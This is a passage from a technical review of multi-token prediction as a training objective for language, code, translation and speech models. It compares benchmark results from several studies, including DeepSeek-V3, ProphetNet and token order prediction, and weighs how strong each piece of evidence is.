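With longer training, multi-token prediction (MTP) compared less favorably with next-token prediction (NTP) on eight of the nine measures. MTP kept a clear advantage on only two, MBPP pass@1 and HumanEval pass@100. The extra training had a far larger effect than the choice of loss, raising the NTP model's MBPP score from 30.0% to 40.7%.

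MTP may help a model learn more from each token, which matters most when the model hasn't yet seen much text. This would also explain why the benefit grew as training text per parameter fell. Teoh mentions that developers in small-scale competitions that limit training data have found that MTP helps a model learn more from the same text. MTP also raised average scores in Aynetdinov and Akbik's experiment with only 10 million words.

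### Summaries, multiple choice and mathematics

Gloeckle and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 200 billion or 500 billion tokens of natural-language text, then fine-tuned each model separately on eight summarization datasets. The table gives the average ROUGE-L scores.

| Training text | NTP | $n=2$ | $n=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion tokens | 26.23 | 26.74 | 26.69 |
| 500 billion tokens | 27.08 | 27.36 | 27.39 |

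With $n = 2$, the gain was 0.51 points after 200 billion tokens and 0.28 after 500 billion. Training the NTP model on the extra 300 billion tokens raised its score by 0.85 points. At 200 billion tokens, predicting one extra token therefore raised the summary score about 60% as much as training on two and a half times the text.

The gains were small but fairly widespread. After 200 billion tokens, the two-token model beat NTP on all eight datasets, although one of these results is not very informative because every model scored about 1 out of 100. After 500 billion tokens, it beat NTP on six. The four-token model beat NTP on seven datasets after both 200 and 500 billion tokens, but after 500 billion it scored almost a full point below NTP on the eighth, WikiSummary.

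Predicting two tokens and predicting four seem to have changed the summaries in different ways. After 500 billion tokens of training, the two-token model raised precision and recall by 0.28 points each. The four-token model raised recall by 0.57 points but lowered precision by 0.09. It covered more of the reference summaries, perhaps just by writing longer ones.

MTP didn't help on multiple-choice and similar standard tests. The two-token model matched NTP throughout training, and the four-token model did slightly worse. In a multiple-choice test, researchers typically compare the probabilities a model assigns to the given answers, so the model doesn't have to plan any text of its own. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that improving results on these tests might require larger models.

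GSM8K requires the model to write out its reasoning. Gloeckle and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt and checked the final answers. After 200 billion training tokens, the two-token model was clearly better than the next-token model, but after 500 billion the next-token model was ahead. The four-token model was worse at both points.

They explain this reversal as they did their induction results, saying that MTP helps only until the model has learned step-by-step reasoning. The explanation fits the scores, but they didn't test it on GSM8K, for example by dropping the extra losses partway through training.

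### Starting from a finished model

Gloeckle and colleagues also tried adding MTP to Meta's language model Llama 2 by training it further on 200 billion tokens of code. They compared this with the same amount of further training on next-token prediction alone.

| Further training | MBPP, pass@1 | HumanEval, pass@1 | APPS, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | 39.6 | 31.4 | 10.0 |
| $n=4$, linear heads | 39.3 | 29.0 | 6.9 |
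| $n=4$, same number of layers | 38.3 | 27.9 | 5.8 |
| $n=4$, three layers added | 42.5 | 28.7 | 7.8 |

The two versions without added layers scored below NTP on all nine measures, including pass@10 and pass@100, and the version with added layers beat NTP on only two. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that the new loss disrupts the model too abruptly and that the model never fully recovers. Mehra and colleagues' finding that a trunk specializes in the next token is consistent with this explanation.

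The opposite order worked better. Gloeckle and colleagues took a model pretrained to predict four tokens and fine-tuned it on CodeContests, a set of competition problems harder than their other benchmarks. They fine-tuned one copy with all four losses and another with only the next-token loss, after removing its extra heads. Both copies solved more problems than a model trained with next-token prediction throughout, regardless of the number of attempts. The copy without the extra heads did best overall.

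This suggests that MTP is more useful for pretraining than for fine-tuning. In pretraining, it can influence which features the trunk learns. By the time of fine-tuning, the trunk already has those features, and the next-token loss is closer to what the model has to do when it generates text. In other fine-tuning studies, Cui and colleagues found slight losses, but Jiang and colleagues found gains.

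### DeepSeek's test of the trade-off

Unlike these comparisons, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* reports both next-token accuracy and the quality of generated output, for models with and without one extra module. DeepSeek used two mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. The small one has 15.7 billion parameters, activates 2.4 billion and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The large one has 228.7 billion, activates 20.9 billion and was trained on 540 billion tokens.

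The two models in each pair had the same training data and, apart from the module, the same architecture. DeepSeek removed the module before testing, so both models generated text in the same way. The first row measures next-token prediction error on the Pile, a varied collection of text, so lower is better. The other rows are percentage scores.

| Test | Small, NTP | Small, MTP | Large, NTP | Large, MTP |
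|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, bits per byte | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| MBPP, pass@1 | 35.8 | 36.8 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 10.7 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 39.0 | 41.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 39.2 | 41.3 | 68.5 | 70.6 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
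| TriviaQA | 56.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| NaturalQuestions | 22.7 | 22.3 | 27.2 | 28.5 |

In DeepSeek's experiments, multi-token prediction (MTP) did not measurably reduce next-token accuracy, and scores rose on eight of the nine other tests at each model size. If a token averages four bytes, a difference of 0.001 bits per byte is about 0.003 nats per token, a tenth of what Teoh measured at 1.2 billion parameters. DeepSeek predicted only one extra token, compared with Teoh's three, and presumably gave it much less weight.

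Average next-token prediction did not improve, so it can't explain the improvement. The model may predict a few important tokens better, offset by slightly worse predictions elsewhere, or its hidden states may be more robust when it continues from its own output. The bits-per-byte average can't distinguish between these explanations.

The most striking gains are on HumanEval, but that benchmark is small. The large model's gain of 9.2 points comes from solving 15 more problems. If we treat the two results as independent samples, that gain is less than twice its standard error of about 5.5 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so its standard errors are smaller. The small model's gain of 6.0 points there is more than three times its standard error, but the large model's gain of 1.7 points is only about one standard error.

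These calculations account for chance in the choice of test problems, but not for variation between training runs. DeepSeek's other experiments show that HumanEval scores can change a lot when bits per byte barely changes. When DeepSeek changed how a large model of the same kind spreads work among its experts, HumanEval rose from 40.2% to 46.3%, while bits per byte improved only from 0.656 to 0.652. The MTP results together are still stronger evidence than any single row of the table, because most of the test scores moved in the same direction at both model sizes.

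DeepSeek's results are also weak evidence against the idea that MTP helps mainly when data is scarce. The small model was trained on far more text per parameter than the large one, yet it gained more on GSM8K. However, the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

### What small models showed in 2026

Teoh's fine-tuning experiment also tests whether the effects of MTP pretraining survive extensive training on the next token alone. The fine-tuning for code used 21 billion tokens of Python, two thirds as many as the pretraining, and the fine-tuning for mathematics used 4.2 billion tokens of problems and solutions. The table gives further code scores in percent.

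| Test | NTP pretraining | MTP pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, pass@16 | 28.9 | 31.7 |
| MBPP, pass@16 | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| MBPP, pass@64 | 58.8 | 59.8 |

MTP scores higher on code in every comparison. But its gain in HumanEval pass@64, from 39.0% to 40.9%, is only about three problems, and the scores for different numbers of attempts come from the same problems, so they are not independent evidence. In mathematics, MTP gained about 12 of the 1,319 problems on GSM8K and lost 8 of the 500 on MATH-500. Without repeated runs, the mathematics results are best read as showing no difference.

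*LightMTP* repeats its runs with different seeds. For the programming test, the researchers mixed about 10% Python code into the pretraining text and tested the models on 90 MBPP problems before and after fine-tuning. For GSM8K, they tested models pretrained mostly on educational web pages, without fine-tuning. All scores are pass@5 percentages, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Training | GSM8K, answer anywhere | GSM8K, required format | MBPP, before fine-tuning | MBPP, after fine-tuning |
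|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | 42.0 ± 2.3 | 4.9 ± 1.4 | 5.0 ± 1.0 | 11.4 ± 1.2 |
| Parallel heads with a transformer layer each | 41.5 ± 1.4 | 4.1 ± 0.1 | 4.8 ± 1.8 | 13.2 ± 2.6 |
| Linear heads | 41.9 ± 0.9 | 4.8 ± 1.2 | 6.0 ± 2.1 | 16.4 ± 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-style modules | 39.2 ± 2.1 | 3.9 ± 0.7 | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 2.5 ± 1.9 |

None of the MTP designs improved GSM8K scores, but these scores are a poor measure of mathematical ability at this level. The first column counts an answer as correct if the right number appears anywhere in the output, which can happen by chance. The second column also measures whether the model copies a format from the examples in its prompt, which all the models mostly failed to do.

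After fine-tuning, models with linear heads scored about five points higher on MBPP than models trained with next-token prediction, well outside the spread between seeds. Some of this gain may come from extra training, since this study trains models with larger heads on more text. The parallel heads with their own transformer layers gained less than two points, which is within the spread.

The researchers also looked at why programs failed, counting errors such as undefined names, bad syntax and missing imports as structural. In one example, an NTP model named a variable "divisor" and then called it "dividor" a few tokens later. Structural errors made up 13.8% of failures with NTP, 12.5% with parallel heads and 12.4% with linear heads. The lower shares with MTP fit the idea that it improves short-range consistency, but the NTP figure varied by 5.5 points between seeds.

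The DeepSeek-style modules in *LightMTP* failed almost completely on code, whereas DeepSeek's own improved it. The *LightMTP* versions had three modules instead of one, a higher λ and far less training, and their next-token predictions were already poor. The design's effect on code evidently depends on the training recipe.

### Use in current large models

Developers of several large models have kept MTP in pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters, that use DeepSeek-V3's MTP strategy unchanged. The paper cites V3's results as the reason and presents no new comparison with NTP in its description of the design.

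Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University used MTP to train the 744-billion-parameter model described in *GLM-5* (2026). They cite better base models as one benefit of MTP, but their changes to the method are aimed at drafting. They note that DeepSeek-V3 trains a single module to predict one extra token, so when it is used to draft two, the second is less likely to be accepted. GLM-5 trains three modules that share parameters. With four drafting steps on a private set of prompts, its average accepted length was 2.76 tokens, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

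Teoh also lists Nemotron 3 and Kimi K3 among the models that use MTP. NVIDIA added a training phase for Nemotron 3 Ultra that brings the extra predictions closer to the main model's next-token predictions, which also helps with drafting. According to Raschka, Qwen3-Next's developers train its MTP module to draft several tokens and provide settings for two programs that run the model this way.

This adoption is weak evidence that MTP improves text, because faster generation is reason enough to use it. DeepSeek measured a 1.8-fold increase in speed from a single module, which would justify training the module even if quality stayed the same. Speed also matters before release, during reinforcement learning, when a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. Teoh notes that generating those answers is often the slowest part.

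Developers who want only speed could train a separate drafter after pretraining, so those who keep multi-token prediction in pretraining may have some confidence that it also improves the main model. Teoh cites reports from NVIDIA and MiniMax, along with the DeepSeek-V3 report, as evidence that it gives higher accuracy than next-token prediction alone. But DeepSeek switched to a separate drafter for V4.1-Flash.

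## What does it do for translation and other encoder-decoder tasks?

In translation, the source sentence determines much of what the decoder writes. An ordinary language model can't reliably predict which city follows "She flew to", but a decoder translating "Sie flog gestern nach New York" can get the city from the source, so it can predict "York" two places ahead almost as easily as "New". Mehra and colleagues chose translation for their experiments because this makes it well suited to multi-token prediction.

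More predictable targets should make the extra losses less noisy and so less harmful to next-token prediction. But the decoder can attend to the source at every step, so it gains less from storing information about later words in advance. The source also constrains a translation's content more than its wording. "She flew to New York yesterday" and "Yesterday she flew to New York" are equally correct, but their words fall in different positions.

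### How BLEU scores a translation

Most of the evidence uses BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with one or more reference translations. For each length $m$ from one to four words, $p_m$ is the share of the translation's sequences that also appear in the reference. With $c$ for the length of the translation and $r$ for the length of the reference,

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\!\big(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\big)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

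The first factor lowers the score of translations that are too short. Researchers add up the counts over a whole test set and usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference translation is "She flew to New York yesterday". The translation "She flew to New Orleans yesterday" matches 5 of 6 single words, 3 of 5 pairs, 2 of 4 triples and 1 of 3 sequences of four, which gives a BLEU score of 53.7. "She traveled to New York yesterday" gets the same score, although it names the right city.

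*Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (2024) notes that BLEU is still a standard measure, even though it agrees less well with human judgment than learned metrics do. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes one learned metric, COMET, which encodes the source, the translation and the reference as vectors and uses a trained network to predict a quality score from them. The translation studies below all report BLEU, so readers may not notice a gain of half a point.

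### Longer horizons in a finished translator

Stern and colleagues give the clearest evidence that training a model to predict further ahead can make its translations worse. They took a finished English-German transformer and trained it for another million steps to predict up to ten tokens. They kept a drafted token only if it matched the model's own next-token choice, so any change in BLEU comes from the extra training.

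Some models were also trained on another model's translations instead of human ones. A model tends to word its translations more consistently than human translators do, which makes later words easier to predict. The table gives BLEU on the development set after training the whole model.

| Horizon | Human translations | Model's translations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.00 | 26.41 |
| 2 | 25.74 | 26.58 |
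| 4 | 25.05 | 26.36 |
| 6 | 24.69 | 26.18 |
| 8 | 24.27 | 26.11 |
| 10 | 23.51 | 25.60 |

The scores at horizon 1 come from models with a frozen trunk, so the safest comparison starts at horizon 2. Between horizons 2 and 10, BLEU fell by 2.2 points with human translations and by 1.0 with more predictable ones, which is consistent with noisy targets causing some of the loss. However, each batch trained one randomly chosen offset, so the next token was trained in half the batches at horizon 2 but a tenth at horizon 10, which may also explain part of the drop.

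With the trunk frozen throughout, BLEU stayed between 25.69 and 26.08 on human translations at every horizon.

Mehra and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in their German-English models. Joint training on two tokens lowered top-five accuracy on the next token by 8.5 points in the smallest model and 5.3 in the largest, compared with fine-tuning on the next token alone. They didn't measure BLEU, so the effect on whole translations is unknown.

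Both studies added the extra predictions to an already trained model. Gloeckle and colleagues also got poor results when they tried this with Llama 2. The two studies are therefore weaker evidence about translation models trained from the start to predict several tokens.

### Predicting which words remain

An earlier line of research asked the decoder to predict all the remaining words, but not their order. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation with Word Predictions*, added this loss to a recurrent translation model. In this report's notation, and for a translation of $T$ words, the extra loss at position $t$ is

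$$-\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\log Q(x_{t+k}\mid x_{\le t},\ \text{source})$$

A multi-step loss has a separate prediction for each offset $k$, but here a single distribution, $Q$, covers all offsets. After "She flew to", the best $Q$ gives "New", "York" and "yesterday" a probability of one third each, even if the decoder can predict the rest of the sentence exactly. The loss therefore trains the decoder to predict which words are still to come, but not their order.

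Weng and colleagues also had the decoder's initial state, which comes from the encoder, predict every word of the translation. Neither addition is used during generation. They trained on about 8 million Chinese-English and 4.5 million German-English sentence pairs.

| Training | Chinese-English BLEU | German-English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.96 | 20.68 |
| Initial state predicts all words | 37.49 | 21.09 |
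| Decoder states predict remaining words | 39.11 | 21.54 |
| Both | 39.49 | 21.98 |
| Ordinary, with dropout | 37.02 | 21.62 |
| Both, with dropout | 39.25 | 21.71 |

Predicting the remaining words raised BLEU by 4.15 points for Chinese-English and 0.86 for German-English. When both systems used dropout, the full method's advantage fell from 4.53 to 2.23 points for Chinese-English and from 1.30 to 0.09 for German-English. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from reducing overfitting, which dropout also does. The word-prediction models also started from the trained baseline, so longer training may explain some of their gain.

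In *Future-Prediction-Based Model for Neural Machine Translation*, Wei and Lin (2018) wanted to stop translations from ending before they covered the whole source. At each step, their decoder predicts the set of words still to come and how many there are. It then averages the embeddings of the predicted words, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the result to its input at the next step.

BLEU rose from 25.14 to 25.79 for English-German and from 25.90 to 27.70 for English-Vietnamese, which had only 133,000 training pairs. On the Vietnamese task, predicting the length alone gave 26.26 and predicting the words alone gave 27.38. But the predicted words also guide the decoder during generation, and Wei and Lin didn't test the word loss without this feedback, so the improvement can't be attributed to the loss alone.

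### A two-step loss for translation

Duan, Chen and colleagues came much closer to today's MTP in *Modeling Future Cost for Neural Machine Translation* (2020). They borrowed the idea of future cost from older translation systems, which estimated how hard the rest of a sentence would be to translate before choosing a phrase. They added a loss for predicting the word after next, given the correct next word.

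With $h_t$ for the decoder's final state, a small network combines $h_t$ with the embedding of $x_{t+1}$ to produce a candidate state $s_t$ and a gate $z_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The new state is

$$f_t = z_t \odot s_t + (1-z_t)\odot h_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The output layer then uses $f_t$ to predict $x_{t+2}$. DeepSeek-V3's first module takes the same two inputs, but it also has an attention layer. Duan and colleagues' network has none, so anything it needs from the earlier words must come from $h_t$, as in Ahn and colleagues' design.

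Model I uses the extra prediction only in training, while Model II also feeds $f_t$ into the next-word prediction when it translates. The table gives BLEU scores for transformers of two sizes.

| Model | English-German | English-French | Chinese-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, ordinary training | 27.42 | 39.13 | 23.93 |
| Base, Model I | 27.97 | 39.68 | 24.48 |
| Base, Model II | 28.17 | 39.96 | 24.84 |
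| Large, ordinary training | 28.45 | 41.07 | 24.55 |
| Large, Model I | 28.98 | 41.79 | 24.96 |
| Large, Model II | 29.12 | 42.02 | 25.13 |

Model I gained 0.55 points on all three language pairs at the base size, and between 0.41 and 0.72 at the larger size. Using the extra state during translation added at most another 0.36 points, so most of the improvement came from the training loss. Model I trained only about 2% more slowly than the ordinary base model. Duan and colleagues used validation data to choose λ, which was 0.7 for the two European pairs. For Chinese-English, it was 0.3 with Model I and 0.5 with Model II.

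These gains contrast with the small loss that Stern and colleagues saw at horizon 2. Duan and colleagues trained the extra prediction from the beginning, gave it the correct next word, and weighted it below the main loss. Neither study shows which of these choices explains the different results.

| Source | Extra prediction | Multi-step loss? | Affects translation directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern and colleagues | each of the next $n$ tokens | yes | no, only its speed |
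| Weng and colleagues | all remaining words, without order | no | no |
| Wei and Lin | all remaining words, without order, and their number | no | yes |
| Duan and colleagues, Model I | the word after next, given the next word | yes, $n = 2$ | no |
| Duan and colleagues, Model II | the word after next, given the next word | yes, $n = 2$ | yes |

### Recent evidence from speech

Few controlled tests of MTP on text translation appear to have been published from 2024 to 2026, and the most detailed recent results concern speech. In *MTP-S2UT*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate French or Spanish speech into English speech. The decoder outputs speech tokens, which a separate program turns into sound. A word such as "hello" takes several tokens, so predicting a few tokens ahead often only completes the current word.

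Wang and colleagues compared ordinary training with four versions of MTP, all of which predict seven tokens with equal weights. The first uses linear heads and the second uses DeepSeek-style modules, both described earlier. The third, from a spoken-dialogue system called VocalNet, removes the correct intermediate tokens from the DeepSeek-style modules. The fourth, their own design, attaches the heads to the third of the decoder's six layers instead of the last.

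The BLEU scores were computed on automatic transcripts of the English speech output. The table's columns also differ in the tokenizer that converts speech to tokens. All the scores use greedy decoding.

| Training | French, S³ | French, HuBERT | French, GLM-4-Voice | Spanish, S³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.79 | 22.02 | 21.62 | 16.67 |
| Linear heads | 21.34 | 22.03 | 21.92 | 16.83 |
| DeepSeek-style modules | 23.38 | 22.73 | 22.99 | 18.94 |
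| VocalNet-style modules | 23.29 | 22.11 | 23.55 | 19.98 |
| Heads on the third layer | 24.36 | 23.59 | 23.97 | 21.87 |

The gains range from almost nothing to 6.6 points. Wang and colleagues say that every version consistently improves translation, but linear heads made no real difference with HuBERT tokens. They scored 23.10, slightly below the 23.33 from ordinary training, when the search kept the ten best partial translations at each step. The linear heads were much smaller than the others, which had three decoder layers each, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of where the heads attach or what they receive.

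MTP gave the largest gains with the tokenizer that did worst under ordinary training. On French, the choice of tokenizer changed the score by 4.2 points with ordinary training but by only 0.8 with heads on the third layer. MTP may therefore be making up for tokens that carry too little meaning on their own, much as it did for Gloeckle and colleagues' byte-level code models.

Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of planning. The decoder's third layer has an additional loss that trains it to predict the English text, so they could see when each word first appeared there. With ordinary training and the S³ tokenizer, words first appeared 51.0% of the way through the sequence on average, compared with 47.4% with heads on the third layer.

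The size of this shift doesn't correspond to the improvement in translation, however. DeepSeek-style modules barely moved the words, to 50.2%, but raised BLEU by 5.6 points. With HuBERT tokens, the VocalNet-style modules moved the words much further, from 49.6% to 42.5%, and raised BLEU by only 0.1. Earlier planning may help, but it can't be the main reason for all of these gains.

### Summaries and questions

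Qi and colleagues pretrained ProphetNet by hiding stretches of text from the encoder and training the decoder to restore them. Predicting ahead is harder in this task than in translation because the source doesn't contain the words the decoder has to write. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to summarize news articles or write questions.

To test the horizon, they pretrained three smaller models and fine-tuned them on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with summaries.

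| Horizon | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.21 | 19.54 | 39.06 |
| 2 | 42.52 | 19.78 | 39.59 |
| 3 | 42.61 | 19.83 | 39.67 |

Predicting a second token raised ROUGE-L by 0.53, about the same as the gain Gloeckle and colleagues found with decoder-only models after 200 billion training tokens. Predicting a third token added almost nothing, but the three-token model also had a lower γ (0.5 instead of 1.0), so a third token with equal weight might have helped more or done harm.

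The 0.09 gain in ROUGE-1 from predicting a third token is also too small to interpret. MASS, an earlier model very similar to the one-token version, scored 42.12, which differs from that version's score by the same amount even though both models predict only the next token.

Qi and colleagues also report a gain without pretraining. On the CNN/DailyMail development set, ProphetNet scored 40.66 on ROUGE-1 and 37.79 on ROUGE-L, compared with 39.19 and 36.69 for an ordinary transformer. They say the two models have the same architecture settings, but they credit the transformer's result to a 2019 paper by Raffel and colleagues, which suggests that they copied the baseline instead of running it themselves. If so, differences in training or decoding could account for part of the gain. For example, they blocked ProphetNet from repeating any three-word sequence in its summaries.

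The full-size ProphetNet also did well at writing a question to match a given passage and answer, scoring 23.91 BLEU compared with 21.63 for UniLM, a different model pretrained on the same 16 gigabytes of text. The comparison doesn't include a one-token ProphetNet, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the multi-token loss.

The multilingual version has the same problem. In *XGLUE*, Liang, Duan and colleagues (2020) pretrained one model in 100 languages to predict two tokens at a time and another to restore damaged text one token at a time. They fine-tuned both on English examples only, then tested them on generating questions and news titles in several languages. The two-token model averaged 10.7 BLEU and the one-token model 9.6.

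Liang and colleagues call this "not a fair comparison" because the models also had different pretraining tasks. The two-token model was wider, with hidden states of 1,024 numbers instead of 768, and its advantage came almost entirely from languages other than English. When both models had training examples in every language, the one-token model scored higher on writing news titles, 22.8 to 16.3.

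### Keyphrases and repetition

Keyphrase generation shows more directly when the extra loss is worth adding. Bahuleyan and El Asri trained models to read the title and abstract of a scientific article and list its keyphrases. With ordinary training, the models produced lists such as "schema integration; sasmint; schema matching; schema integration", and more than a quarter of the phrases they generated were repeats.

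They tried two remedies. One was a three-token horizon with harmonic weights. The other, unlikelihood training, penalizes the model for giving probability to tokens that it should avoid, in this case those already in the list. For each such token $c$, the penalty is

$$-\log\big(1 - P(c)\big)$$

If the model gives "schema" a 50% chance of appearing again, the penalty is 0.69, while at a 1% chance it is 0.01. Bahuleyan and El Asri used separate penalties for generating a token from the vocabulary and copying one from the source, because the model can do either. F1 here is based on matching keyphrases.

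| Training | F1 | Duplicate keyphrases | Duplicate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.274 | 26.6% | 36.0% |
| Ordinary + multi-step loss | 0.265 | 12.6% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary + generation penalty | 0.277 | 12.0% | 19.8% |
| Ordinary + both penalties | 0.269 | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Both penalties + multi-step loss | 0.255 | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| Both penalties + multi-step loss + penalties on future tokens | 0.256 | 4.9% | 11.7% |

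Added to ordinary training, the multi-step loss cut duplicate keyphrases by more than half, at a small cost in F1. The penalty on generated tokens cut them by about as much and slightly raised F1. (Bahuleyan and El Asri ran the ordinary baseline with other researchers' code, so some of the difference from the first row may come from the software.)

Adding the multi-step loss to both penalties made the results slightly worse on both measures. The two methods seem to overlap. The penalties target repetition directly, whereas predicting later tokens discourages it only indirectly, by making the decoder represent what comes next. Once the penalties have removed most of the duplicates, the multi-step loss has few left to prevent but still competes for the capacity of a small model.

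The drop in F1 came mostly from missing keyphrases. Precision hardly changed, from 0.277 to 0.274, but recall fell from 0.261 to 0.239. The average list shrank from 5.0 phrases to 4.6, while the articles' real lists averaged 5.3. Applying the penalties to future tokens as well reduced duplicates to their lowest level but didn't restore recall.

In Weng and colleagues' German-English results, the extra loss similarly helped the ordinary system but added almost nothing once both systems used dropout. A developer who wants to fix a specific fault, such as repetition or overfitting, should therefore compare the multi-step loss with a direct remedy as well as with ordinary training.

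Bahuleyan and El Asri tested seven more datasets, where adding the multi-step loss to the penalties lowered F1 on five and raised it on two. Two of the seven, news articles and questions from an online forum, had their own training sets, and on these F1 fell by only 0.001. The researchers suggest that the penalties had already brought repetition on these two datasets close to the level in the real lists, leaving little room for improvement.

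## Do coarser future targets cost less?

After "She flew to", the word twenty places later is nearly impossible to predict, but "hotel" may well appear within the next few sentences. Ordinary multi-token prediction (MTP) rewards a model only for predicting the exact token at each position. Several newer methods relax this target by training the model to predict the order in which tokens will appear, which tokens will appear at all, or a vector that represents later text (a latent target). These easier targets are meant to do less harm to next-token prediction while still training the trunk to encode information about later text.

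### Ranking tokens by how soon they appear

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, trained a small transformer with 16 prediction heads and plotted each head's loss. The loss stayed higher and fell more slowly for heads that predicted more distant tokens. They concluded that predicting the exact future tokens is too hard to be a good extra task, and proposed token order prediction (TOP) instead.

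TOP gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a score based on $d$, the distance to its next appearance, within a window of $W$ tokens:

$$y_t(v) = \begin{cases} W - d & \text{if } 0 < d \le W \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Softmax turns these scores into a target distribution. An extra output layer, $U_{\text{TOP}}$, reads the trunk's final state $h_t$ and learns to match that distribution:

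$$L_{\text{TOP}} = -\sum_t \sum_v \text{softmax}(y_t)_v \,\log \text{softmax}(U_{\text{TOP}}h_t)_v$$

If only "New York yesterday" remains after "She flew to", the target is 67% "New", 24% "York" and 9% "yesterday". Each token's share is smaller than the one before it by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. When the upcoming tokens all differ, TOP therefore amounts to a geometric discount with γ ≈ 0.37, applied to a single distribution that covers every offset. In a long text, the next token gets 63% of the target, and the first four upcoming tokens together get 98%. Zuhri and colleagues set the window to the length of the whole training text, but tokens more than a few places away hardly affect the loss. This may be why windows from 4 to 4,096 tokens gave broadly similar results.

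The extra output layer's parameter count is the hidden size times the vocabulary size, or 131 million for a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000. By Zuhri and colleagues' formula, three transformer-layer heads of the same width would have about 805 million parameters.

They trained the smallest models on 52 billion tokens of educational web text and the two larger sizes on 104 billion. The MTP models predicted four tokens. The averages below are percentages across eight tests of knowledge and common sense. For perplexity, lower is better.

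| Measure | NTP | Parallel heads | DeepSeek-style | TOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 340 million parameters | 36.2 | 36.2 | 34.1 | 37.0 |
| Average, 1.8 billion | 44.0 | 44.6 | 43.8 | 46.0 |
| Average, 7 billion | 49.3 | 48.7 | 47.7 | 50.7 |
| LAMBADA perplexity, 1.8 billion | 11.38 | 13.69 | 13.32 | 11.19 |
| LAMBADA perplexity, 7 billion | 7.97 | 8.99 | 8.52 | 7.64 |

TOP had the best average at every size, and it improved LAMBADA perplexity where both kinds of MTP made it worse. But at 7 billion parameters, more than half of its gain over NTP came from one test, TriviaQA, where the score rose from 24.3% to 30.9%. LAMBADA also tests only the last word of each passage, so it is an unreliable measure of general next-token accuracy.

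Zuhri and colleagues then trained the larger models further on mathematics or code.

| Test | Parameters | NTP | Parallel heads | DeepSeek-style | TOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.8 billion | 39.2 | 38.6 | 2.7 | 45.6 |
| GSM8K | 7 billion | 53.5 | 50.8 | 7.5 | 55.6 |
| MATH | 1.8 billion | 13.3 | 15.0 | 3.7 | 16.7 |
| MATH | 7 billion | 21.7 | 19.3 | 6.4 | 20.4 |
| HumanEval, pass@16 | 1.8 billion | 30.4 | 30.7 | 20.1 | 32.4 |
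| HumanEval, pass@16 | 7 billion | 36.2 | 35.2 | 24.6 | 34.5 |
| MBPP, pass@16 | 1.8 billion | 41.3 | 44.3 | 27.8 | 40.7 |
| MBPP, pass@16 | 7 billion | 44.6 | 45.7 | 39.0 | 48.5 |

TOP beat NTP on three of the four tests at 1.8 billion parameters but on only two at 7 billion. The DeepSeek-style models nearly failed at mathematics, although they had done reasonably well before this further training. The researchers suspect overfitting. DeepSeek's own models improved on GSM8K with the extra module, so these scores are weak evidence about the design.

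The comparison with parallel heads doesn't isolate the effect of the target either. The MTP models had three fewer trunk layers than the TOP models, to make room for their heads. They also weighted all four offsets equally, so λ was 3. Only about 37% of TOP's extra loss concerns tokens after the next one. If the rest is counted as next-token loss, λ is 0.37/1.63, or roughly 0.23. TOP may reduce next-token accuracy less simply because it puts less weight on later tokens.

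This also makes sense of a result that surprised Zuhri and colleagues. They varied the balance between the two losses in their smallest model, using

$$L = (1-\alpha)L_{\text{NTP}} + \alpha L_{\text{TOP}}$$

The highest setting, α = 0.9, did best on most tests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy was 28.8% with NTP, 29.4% with equal weights and 30.7% with α = 0.9. Even at α = 0.9, the next token gets about 67% of the total weight (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.63).

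On star graphs with five paths of length five, the TOP model, which was trained with the ranking target, found the right path every time. MTP models that predicted four exact tokens found it just under 20% of the time, no better than picking a path at random.

### Summarizing what comes later

Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, look much further ahead. Their method, future summary prediction, has one extra head, a single transformer layer, that predicts a summary of the text from two places ahead onward. In the simpler version, the summary is a bag of tokens, which records whether each vocabulary token $i$ appears in the window but not where:

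$$a_i = 1 \text{ if } i \in \{x_{t+2},\dots,x_{t+\tau}\}, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The head gives each token its own probability $p_i$ of appearing, and the loss is

$$-\sum_i w_i\big[a_i\log p_i + (1-a_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

After "She flew to", the bag contains "York" and "yesterday". Both can have a probability close to 1, whereas under softmax their probabilities could sum to at most 1. The weights $w_i$ can be larger for rarer, more informative tokens.

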